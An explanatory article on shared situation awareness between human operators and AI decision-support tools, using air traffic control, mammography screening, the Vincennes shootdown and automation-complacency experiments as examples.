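# Shared situation awareness and sense-making between human operators and AI decision-support tools

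## What does it mean for an operator and an AI tool to share awareness of a situation?

Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members hold the same correct picture of what they all need to know. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers developed it for human teams, such as the two pilots on a flight deck or the staff of a command post, but many now apply it to teams in which one member is software. The term needs care here because a program can store and process data about a situation without noticing or understanding anything in the way a colleague does.

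A decision-support tool is a program that detects, predicts, recommends or summarises for an operator, who makes the decision. The operator monitors or controls a process and is responsible for the outcome. In a critical operation, a wrong or late decision can kill people or do grave damage. On a hospital ward, for example, a sepsis-prediction tool uses vital signs and laboratory results from the patient record to compute the risk that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and decides on treatment. In an air traffic control centre, a conflict-detection tool projects aircraft paths some minutes ahead and flags any two aircraft that it predicts will pass too close. The controller decides whether to turn one of them, change its height or leave both alone.

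### Two aircraft at three levels

Suppose two airliners, A and B, fly level at 35,000 feet and 480 knots, which is eight nautical miles a minute. A heads east and B heads north, and their tracks cross 80 miles ahead of A and 84 miles ahead of B. Controllers commonly have to keep aircraft at the same height at least five miles apart. If nothing changes, A and B will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over ten minutes, so the conflict-detection tool flags them.

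The standard account of situation awareness, Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The controller perceives when she reads the heights and positions of A and B from the display. She understands when she recognises that two aircraft at the same height on crossing tracks are a problem. She projects when she judges how close they will come, and when. Endsley presents attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. A controller with fifteen other flights may never read B's height, or may read it and then forget it while dealing with another flight.

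The tool has a counterpart at each level, though the counterpart consists of data, rules and computed paths.

| Level | What the tool holds | What the controller holds | What both need | Where they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Radar positions, reported heights, filed routes, and the instructions that someone has typed in | What she has looked at on the display and heard on the radio | Position, height and assigned height of A and B | She has told B by radio to descend and has not yet typed it in; or she has not looked at B for two minutes |
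| Comprehension | A rule: under five miles at the same height counts as a conflict | What the pair means among her other traffic, and whether she has already dealt with it | Whether the pair still needs action | The tool flags a conflict that she has solved; or she takes a real conflict for a solved one |
| Projection | Two paths computed from route, speed and forecast wind | Two expected paths, together with what she and the pilots intend | Where A and B will be in ten minutes, and how certain that is | The wind forecast is wrong; or she expects a descent that the pilot never began |

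A small error in the data can change the projection a lot. If a headwind missing from the forecast slows B to 460 knots instead of 480, the two aircraft pass 5.3 miles apart and there is no conflict. A controller who has just heard another pilot complain about the wind may have good reason to doubt the flag.

The unrecorded descent is the more troublesome case. Suppose the controller has told B to descend to 33,000 feet and heard the pilot confirm, but has not yet entered the instruction. The flag is out of date, and she is right to ignore it. Suppose instead that the pilot of another flight with a similar call sign took the instruction and confirmed it, and she did not catch the mistake. B stays level and the flag is correct, but she ignores it for the same reason. The flag is the same in both cases, but she could tell them apart by checking B's reported height again.

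### What has to be common, and what does not

Pilots do not fly alone, as Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen note in a chapter on measuring pilots' awareness, and the same is largely true of controllers, nurses and officers of the watch. Endsley therefore extended her model to groups. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. It fails if one member has information that another needs but lacks. Shared situation awareness covers only the requirements that members have in common. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, illustrates the difference with weather in a military operation. An air planner needs to know how a storm affects flight patterns and delays, while an army planner needs to know how it affects troop positions and supply vehicles. Neither needs the other's full display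 all the time, but each should be able to call up the parts that affect both.

The same holds for aircraft A and B. The controller and the tool both need the assigned heights, but she doesn't need the grid of wind values used to compute the paths, and the tool doesn't need her plans for aircraft on the far side of the sector. The information they share must also be correct. If she enters a descent that B never makes, she and the tool will have the same wrong height for B.

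Writers on human–machine teams often use the two terms interchangeably. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) do so openly in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, and cite others who do. This makes more sharing sound like a goal in itself, when for many pieces of information the sensible aim is for the right party to have them.

The National Academies committee thinks that a person and an AI system working as teammates need a common picture of the outside world, and that each also needs an up-to-date model of the task (who is doing what at the moment), of the other party, and of its own limits. For software, "self-awareness" means only that it tracks its own performance and capabilities; the committee explicitly sets consciousness aside. The committee also sees much room for mismatch, since people and AI systems take in information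 through different channels and interpret it with different models. It leaves the question of how much shared awareness a given task requires to future research.

### Attention and common ground

Two people can look at the same thing without doing so together. Developmental psychologists call looking together joint attention, and infants begin to do it towards the end of their first year. A baby who turns to look at the toy her mother is looking at has followed her gaze, but in joint attention each is also aware that the other is attending to the toy. The baby glances from the toy to her mother's face and back, and before long she points at things so that her mother will look too.

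Controllers who sit side by side constantly show each other what they have noticed. When one points to aircraft B's label and the other nods, each can then count on the other to have B in mind. The conflict-detection tool turns aircraft A and B red, and they stay red whether the controller has studied the pair, glanced past it or not looked at all. If she has to click to acknowledge the alert, the system records that she responded, but not how she interpreted it. An eye tracker could show that she looked at B's label, but people can look at a number without taking it in. The tool can therefore have data about the aircraft she is looking at without reliable information about what she has noticed.

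Common ground, the wider notion, is the knowledge and assumptions that parties to a joint task share and can rely on each other to hold. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 how people build it in conversation. A speaker says something, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and both continue until they have good enough reason, for the purpose at hand, to believe that the listener has understood. Air traffic control has made this a rule. When a controller says "descend to 33,000 feet", the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for errors.

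In 2005, Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods extended the idea from conversation to joint activity, meaning work in which people depend on one another's actions. In their account, the parties must be able to predict each other's actions, have enough common ground, and be willing to let each other redirect what they do. These requirements rest on what they called the basic compact, a usually unspoken commitment to keep coordinating and to warn the partner if one can no longer do one's part. They also described a typical breakdown, in which one party wrongly assumes that the other knows something and neither has any reason to check, as happened with B's missing descent.

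A tool can meet some of these conditions. It is predictable if the controller can learn when it will flag a pair. She can redirect it if it lets her change a threshold or enter a new route. Common ground is possible in only one direction, because she can learn which inputs the tool uses and which it lacks, but the tool holds at best a thin record of her instructions and clicks. A program cannot make a commitment, but its designers can, and they can build in a substitute, such as a warning that appears when the radar data become too poor for a sound prediction.

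The National Academies committee treats common ground as another name for shared situation awareness and prefers the latter term, because some researchers have found common ground hard to apply and lacking in measures. That may be a fair choice for measurement, but the two differ in the example. Every item the tool stores about A and B may match what the controller believes, so the pair would get a perfect score on a test of shared awareness. If she does not know whether the tool has the new assigned height, she still cannot rely on the tool to have it and has to check.

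Researchers disagree about whether better technology could let AI systems share awareness with people. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, contrasts older software, where awareness runs only from person to machine, with AI systems that also use sensors to recognise the user's physiological state, behaviour and intentions, so that awareness runs both ways. Xu acknowledges that current technology does not yet fully achieve this, and wants people to keep the final decision regardless. Humr and colleagues hold that autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people. They argue that such systems lack a repertoire of responses as varied as the situations they meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback channel that works as pain and pleasure do in animals.

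That argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and parts of it look too strong. Some conflict-detection tools already let a controller try out a turn on the screen and compute where the aircraft would then go, which is a modest form of reasoning about alternatives. But Xu's case rests on capabilities that do not yet exist, and a sensor that detects tiredness does not show whether the controller has understood that B is still level. It seems safest to say that a tool and an operator can have the same information about particular items, such as an assigned height, but that in ordinary use they do not have the mutual knowledge that two colleagues have.

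Awareness of A and B also depends on the controller having the right explanation of what they are doing. Sense-making is the process of finding an explanation for what is happening and revising it when the data do not fit. Klein and colleagues call a person's current explanation a frame. If B fails to descend, the controller has to ask whether the pilot is slow, the height readout is faulty, or someone else took the instruction.

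Automation researchers have names for three ways a tool can reduce shared awareness. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation requires, for example when the controller stops scanning for crossings that the tool has not flagged. Automation bias means relying on a tool's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, such as when she turns aircraft A because the tool recommends it, even though the display shows another aircraft in the way. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which setting a system is in or what that setting will do, such as when she believes the tool checks every aircraft in the sector but someone has set it to check only those above 30,000 feet.

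### Does the concept explain anything?

If A and B do come too close, the investigation may well find that the controller "lost situation awareness". Researchers have long disputed whether such a finding explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticised concepts of this type, using complacency as their main example. They argued that these concepts replace one label with another, when scientists should break a large notion down into specifics that can be measured, that the concepts cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

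The second charge, that the explanation is circular, is the serious one. The controller is said to have missed the conflict because she had lost situation awareness, but the evidence that she had lost it is that she missed the conflict. The psychologist John Flach warned of this circularity as early as 1995. *The Field Guide*, Dekker's handbook for accident investigators, also warns that large psychological labels can give an illusion of understanding and "hide more than they explain". The charge has a moral side too, because investigations, inquests and court cases have adopted the term and hold a loss of situation awareness against individual practitioners. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted the field to move away from inferred states of mind and towards the characteristics of performance. For the controller, that would mean establishing where she looked, what she said on the radio and what the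 display showed at the time.

Automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments in which researchers measured situation awareness, workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also insisted that awareness is distinct from performance. A controller may have a perfect picture of A and B and still choose a bad turn, or have no picture at all and get a good outcome by luck. This answers the charge of circularity where researchers measured awareness separately from the outcome, but it does little for accident reports, because investigators have only the outcome to go on.

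In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues set out an account of distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment rather than to individuals. Each person or device holds a different part of it, and the parts need to be compatible but not identical. A loss of awareness is therefore a failure of the system. For A and B, an analyst using this account would trace the new assigned height from the controller's voice to the pilot and to the computer, and ask why entering it into the computer depended on someone finding time to type.

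*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites an example that fits this view, though it uses the example for a different purpose. Richard Cook and David Woods had studied operating theatres that received new monitors for heart-bypass patients. Before each operation, technicians had to work out which pressure sensor fed which channel, label the channels, zero the sensors and call up a suitable window. The anaesthetic team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only after this was done. Staff came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen. A test of what the anaesthetist knew during the operation would have missed most of the setup work that this knowledge depended on.

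Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Those pilots lacked situation awareness, but describing the crashes that way directs attention to the cockpit, when the reasons lay in design and training decisions that others had made long before.

Endsley has objected to the distributed account of situation awareness, arguing that displays and computers hold information but awareness requires someone to interpret it. She seems to have the stronger argument about how to use the word "awareness", and a conflict-detection tool is a good illustration. But the distributed account leads to more useful questions after an accident, and a designer can accept those questions without attributing awareness to a screen.

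If awareness is distinct from performance, researchers can test whether it predicts performance. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis pooled earlier studies, which mostly measured awareness by scoring people's answers to questions asked during or after a simulation. The National Academies committee cites it for 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. The average correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.53 depending on the method of questioning, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

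These figures are too high. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that Endsley had averaged only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. (Their critique has the earlier date because her article had already appeared online.) She reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is plausible, since knowing B's height should not make anyone faster at handing over a different flight, but she used the significance of each correlation to judge whether the awareness was relevant. With 24 participants, the median in these studies, such a filter excludes any correlation below about 0.27, whatever the true correlation is.

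Endsley also gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if it contained a single significant result. Bakdash and colleagues calculated how easily a paper could meet this standard. If the true correlation is 0.29 and there are 24 participants, one test has a 41 per cent chance of being significant, but a paper with three tests has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent, of containing at least one significant result. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned 139 further results without giving usable figures.

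Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) later searched the literature more thoroughly and collected 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, which means that measured awareness accounts for about seven per cent of the variance in performance. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness matters a good deal in some settings, while in others it hardly matters or even goes with worse performance. The most recent synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and also reports a moderate positive link with task performance. Among the factors that might shape awareness, the type of task had the strongest association with it, which fits the systems view better than explanations that blame careless individuals.

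So the concept has passed a test it could have failed, though the result was much weaker than its supporters claimed. It is still useful for stating exactly what an operator did or did not know about A and B at a given moment, but it does not explain why she did not know something. Bakdash and co-authors warn, based on their results, that a display or training course that raises awareness scores may not meaningfully improve how people do the job.

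## How does a tool change what the operator looks at?

A decision-support tool can affect a decision before it recommends anything, by changing where the operator looks. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, and they shift their gaze roughly three times a second. The controller watching aircraft A and B cannot read two labels on opposite sides of the display at once, so anything that keeps her eyes on one label longer leaves less time for the others.

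Designers direct attention in several ways. A highlight draws the eye because its colour or movement differs from its surroundings. Ranking affects what the operator looks at first. A nurse with thirty patients sorted by sepsis risk, for example, starts at the top and may be called away before she reaches the bottom. An alarm interrupts the operator wherever she is looking, and she must then find out what set it off. A mark on an image, such as a box around a suspicious spot on an X-ray, points to one place, and the reader may assume that unmarked areas are clear.

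A mark can draw an operator's attention to an item, but it doesn't make the item easier to see. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, researchers drew yellow boxes around every item in displays of 24, so the boxes didn't indicate which item was the target. People missed fewer of the faintest targets and took no longer, but the boxes made no difference to high-contrast targets in the first experiment. The boxes probably helped by drawing attention to faint items that people would otherwise have passed over. Problems arise because a real tool marks only some items.

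### Gains on marked targets, losses on unmarked ones

In *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) studied this by having participants search simulated terrain for targets such as tanks and soldiers. Participants wore a see-through helmet display that superimposed symbols on the scene, and on some trials a cue pointed to the target. The researchers also hid a rarer and more important target, a nuclear device, which the tool never cued. Cues helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device when it appeared in the same scene.

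In this and later experiments by the same group, cues in the helmet display helped more than similar cues on a hand-held screen, because people did not have to look down and work out which part of the terrain the screen referred to. But laying symbols over the scene was also part of the reason small unmarked objects became harder to detect.

Newer headsets have not removed the problem. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people look for a target among 48 objects in a room, with cues that were sometimes wrong. The cues helped people search quickly and accurately but could be too persuasive. Cues help people find cued targets more consistently than they hurt the search for important uncued ones, and in some recent work the harm has appeared only as a trend.

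A tool can help an operator find the targets it marks while making her miss more of those it doesn't, and the loss may not show in the average. Suppose an operator working alone finds 80 of 100 targets. A tool marks 80 of the 100, and with its help she finds 95 per cent of the marked ones, which is 76. Of the 20 unmarked targets, she used to find 16 and now finds 12. Her total rises from 80 to 88, but she misses twice as many unmarked targets as before. Whether the tool is worth using depends on what those 20 targets are. If they are the rare and dangerous kind, as in the nuclear-device experiment, the overall result may be worse despite the higher total.

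### Marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection software marks possible abnormalities on medical images for a doctor to examine. In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tested how it affects search with 47 volunteers without medical training. The volunteers looked for a target in artificial images textured like mammograms (breast X-rays) while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. For some volunteers, a simulated tool marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the harmless items.

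When the marks showed where a target might be, the volunteers detected targets better overall, but they examined less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than people who worked without the tool. In a second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was instead of where to look, and there was neither a benefit nor a significant loss on unmarked targets. So the loss seems to come at least partly from the way the marks guide the search. Checking a trusted tool less often is a separate cause, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

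Professionals can also miss what a tool fails to mark. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave specialist readers in Britain mammograms that included cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers who had the software found fewer of these cancers than readers who saw the same films without it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues analysed more than 600,000 screening mammograms from ordinary practice in the United States. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with computer-aided detection and 87.3 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. But radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected a significantly smaller share of cancers when they used it. The study was not randomised, so differences between the women or the clinics may account for some of the gap.

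That software was much weaker than today's. It marked many normal images, and radiologists learned to dismiss most of the marks. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without a modern AI tool. The tool made them better at telling cancer from normal tissue, raising the area under the curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) from 0.93 to 0.97. With it, the radiologists looked at 9.5 per cent of the breast area instead of 11.1, and spent 5.4 seconds on the region of the cancer instead of 4.4. Their search narrowed, as the volunteers' had in 2012, but this time mostly onto the right places.

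Large trials also favour the new tools. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, whose final results appeared in 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for the standard method with two readers, and false alarms did not increase. The AI also decided which images needed two readers, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the marks. A better average also does not show that readers have kept their skill at finding cancers the AI leaves unmarked. Researchers would have to count those cancers separately, and there are few of them when the tool is good.

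### One number and two aircraft

Pointing out an object helps only if the operator and the tool use the same label for the same object. On 3 July 1988 a mismatch in labels may have contributed to the deaths of 290 people, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and was climbing towards Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The missile hit seven minutes and eight seconds after radar first detected the airliner.

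The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner climbed the whole way. But just before Captain Will Rogers fired, he heard reports that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

Dotterway's (1992) Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, reports an explanation that Rogers gave her in interviews. Ships in the area shared radar data over a radio link and identified each aircraft by a four-digit track number. The Vincennes labelled the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides detected it at almost the same moment and eventually reported it as 4131. Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, matched the two reports to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did this automatically, without alerting the operators.

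According to Rogers, the destroyer Spruance then happened to assign track number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship joining the link passed that track to the Vincennes. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the aircraft's symbol on the screen, and read out the data for the A-6.

| Track number | Aircraft | Distance from the Vincennes at 06:52 GMT | Height | Speed |
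|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4131 | Iran Air Flight 655 | about 20 to 25 miles | about 8,400 to 10,000 feet, climbing | about 360 knots |
| 4474 | The A-6 jet, on Rogers's account | 110 miles | 11,900 feet, and descending on Rogers's account | 448 knots |

The tapes support part of this story. They show that one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and received the data in the table's second row. Rogers remembered hearing 12,000 feet and 459 knots, which is close to those figures. Dotterway plotted 18 altitudes that crew members recalled. Most of those up to 06:52 were within 2,000 feet of the recorded altitude, but many of the later ones were thousands of feet too low. She concluded that the crew had probably been reading data from two aircraft.

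Her plots are weaker evidence than the tapes. The US Department of Defense inquiry traced one remembered altitude, 7,800 feet, to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Several of the low points on her plots have that value. She also had no testimony from the operator who called up track number 4474, so there is no evidence that he was answering the captain or that he passed on what he read.

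The wrong data could have suggested that the aircraft was descending, but the timing also makes it very unlikely that they supplied the figures for the later reports of descent. Track 4474 disappeared from the system forty seconds after the operator called it up, so it was gone before 06:53:45. The inquiry found that the captain received correct heights until about then, and that the reports of descent came afterwards.

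The inquiry said that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but this does not refute Rogers. It found that 4131 never stood for two aircraft, whereas his claim concerns the reuse of 4474. The investigators suggested instead that a crew member under stress might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, or might have read out distances that others took for heights. They couldn't confirm these explanations either. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, nevertheless presents the mix-up as fact. He says the Aegis computer reassigned the number, whereas Dotterway says the Spruance did. *The Vincennes incident*, a later article that uses data from the inquiry, calls the mix-up one possible explanation, which is all the evidence supports.

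There is better evidence for a second confusion on the same ship about what a reading referred to. Aircraft carry transponders, which reply to radio queries with a code, and only military aircraft reply in Mode II. The Vincennes's identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas. The symbol followed the aircraft, but the equipment kept accepting replies from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, because he had to move that area by hand. His readout showed a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that he had matched the reply to the wrong aircraft, and that it had probably come from a military plane on the ground.

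The ship's radio warnings had a similar defect. They gave a course, speed and position for an "unknown aircraft", so a pilot could not be sure a warning was meant for him. The investigators recommended adding the aircraft's transponder code. They also asked for a setting to make the query area follow the selected aircraft, and for the large screens to show altitude, which officers could not see there. They did not ask for a warning when a track number changes, which would have addressed the problem Rogers described.

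It is also unclear how much any of this affected the decision. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, doubted that the altitude reports alone had settled it, given the gunfight and the short time available. The inquiry thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Crews using the same track number could also still have different pictures of the aircraft. The Vincennes announced that she would take track 4131, the same number that the Sides was using, while the radar on the Sides showed a climbing aircraft that posed no threat, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Cox writes that the captain of the Sides assumed that the cruiser's better radar gave her a better picture, and he kept his own assessment to himself.

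### Tools that follow the operator's gaze

A tool can also use where the operator is looking as an input. An eye tracker films her eyes and, after she has looked at a few known points, computes where on the display she is looking. Software compares that position with the objects on the screen and records when she last looked at each. If she has not looked at aircraft B for two minutes and its height has changed, the tool can highlight it for her. It can also withhold alerts about things she has just looked at, which avoids some needless alarms. In 2009, Luke Fletcher and Alexander Zelinsky described a test car they had fitted with such a system. It detected road signs, compared their positions with the driver's gaze, and could warn him about a sign he had probably missed.

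Gaze data are better evidence that an operator missed something than that she noticed it. If the controller has not looked near B's label, she has almost certainly not read the new height from it, though she may have heard it on the radio. But she can look at the label without taking in the height. Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe demonstrated this in 2013 by asking 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in scans to which they had added a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

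Researchers have therefore tried to estimate awareness itself by combining gaze with signals from the body. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, had 31 people operate a simplified aircraft simulator for 24 minutes. Participants watched dials, took over when the autopilot failed, answered radio calls and kept fuel tanks at the right level. Sensors recorded their eye movements, electrical brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance.

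Every two minutes or so the screen went blank and the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of Endsley's three levels. A perception question might be whether a pump was on, a comprehension question whether a tank was filling or emptying, and a projection question whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds. The researchers then fitted statistical models to predict the scores from the sensor data, and tested the models on data they had held back.

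They report accuracy as Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average score.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using features from all sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate model for each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
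| Eye tracking and brain activity, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals carry information. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the sensor data, none of 50 repetitions did as well as the real models. But the predictions are rough, since a Q² of 0.41 means that the typical error is still about 77 per cent of the error from ignoring the sensors and guessing the average. Comprehension is the least settled result, since its score ranges from 0.00 to 0.29 depending on how the models use the sensors.

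Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. Smith and colleagues averaged each person's scores over three successive trials, a span of about six minutes, and the data they held back for testing came from the same people as the data used to build the models. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning which participants were generally more aware, without detecting when any of them lost track of something. A controller who has misread B's height needs a warning within seconds, and the tool has to identify B as the problem. The researchers write that the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening during real work. The brain-activity electrodes are also a burden, because they took the longest of the sensors to fit and are sensitive to movement.

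For now, the more dependable use of gaze data is to remind an operator of something she hasn't looked at. Like any cue, the reminder can draw her attention away from something more important that the tool has not detected.

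## Why do operators stop checking a tool that is usually right?

Operators look at the raw data less often when a tool has been right for months. A controller whose conflict-detection tool has caught every crossing since spring has little reason to scan for crossings herself, and saving that time is a large part of why her employer bought the tool.

People in aviation worried about complacency before anyone had measured it. In 1992, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues still listed it among the potential drawbacks of automation in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report for the US Navy. Pilots who relied too much on automatic systems might become complacent, lose track of what the aircraft was doing, and struggle to return to flying by hand. The following year, members of the same laboratory published an experiment on complacency.

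### A steady tool and an erratic one

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person had to keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick, switch pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watch engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time.

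A computer routine did the third task, watching gauges, for the participants. It normally detected and corrected malfunctions, and participants had to step in only when it missed one. This task requires the simplest decision of the three, because anyone who notices the signal knows which button to press. A participant who failed to respond had therefore most likely failed to notice the signal. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes how the Navy used variants of the same three tasks.

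The researchers set the routine to catch either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

People with the unchanging routine noticed about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82 per cent for people with the changing routine. The gap appeared after about twenty minutes. High reliability alone cannot explain it, since the unchanging groups included people whose routine missed seven of every sixteen malfunctions. People seem to stop paying attention to a routine that always behaves the same way, even when it performs poorly.

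In a second experiment, the participants had only the gauges to watch. They were very efficient at noticing the malfunctions that the routine missed, whether the routine was steady or erratic. So boredom alone doesn't explain the first result. People neglected the gauges when they had other work to do, as a controller with fifteen flights always does.

The experiment probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, because even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes. No control centre would keep a conflict-detection tool that unreliable, and a controller may go months without seeing a failure.

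### Missed events and wrong instructions

The 1993 routine could fail only by missing problems, but many decision-support tools also recommend actions. An operator makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and a commission error when she follows wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, gives fuller figures.

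Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

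| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(In the second row any response counted as noticing the event. The last figure in the third row comes from subtraction.)

The aid helped overall. Students who had it got about eleven more events right when the aid was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong. The journal article opens its findings with the statement that people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know both the overall benefit and the loss when the tool is wrong, along with some idea of how much harm each kind of error does.

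The losses may also look larger here than they would in practice. Students working without the aid caught 97 per cent of the six events that it missed, but only 82 per cent of the 88 that it got right, so the aid happened to fail on easy events. A real tool may fail on cases that are also hard for people, some of which an operator would have missed without it.

Blind faith does not explain the errors. The students thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when in fact it announced 94 per cent. They underrated it and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, with the correct reading on the same screen. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. (A summary sentence in the report has this last relation the wrong way round.)

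Skitka then tested whether people make fewer errors in pairs. She had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect either.

Results from pilots matter more than results from students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator whose automation sometimes failed without warning, for instance by not changing altitude as the pilot had instructed. The pilots missed roughly half of these failures, and more experienced pilots missed more of them. When the researchers staged a false engine-fire warning that the other engine instruments contradicted, almost all the pilots shut the engine down.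 They had earlier said that they would not do this on a warning message alone. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

That false memory is a problem for accident investigators who interview the crew, because the pilots would have said in good faith that they had checked.

### How attention moves away from the raw data

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency and automation bias together, arguing that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They describe a loop, which is easiest to follow with the controller and her conflict-detection tool.

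An air traffic controller often has several tasks to do at once, one of which the tool can do. How ready she is to leave that task to the tool depends on its record, how consistently it behaves, her attitude to automation and how busy she is. She then pays less attention to the raw positions and heights, which can mean looking at them less often or looking without working out what they imply. She becomes less aware of which aircraft might cross paths, but because the tool is right, nothing goes wrong. She has more time for the radio, her work goes well, and the next time she pays a little less attention to the raw data.

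Only a failure with visible consequences interrupts the loop of growing trust and less checking. If the tool misses a crossing between two aircraft and the controller finds out, she will trust it less and scan more, at least for a while. But she won't learn about the miss if the aircraft happen to pass safely.

In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers a conflict-detection aid and then made it miss a conflict. Controllers who also missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who spotted it. But in experiments by Manzey and his colleagues, some people accepted an aid's wrong diagnosis even after calling up the readings that contradicted it.

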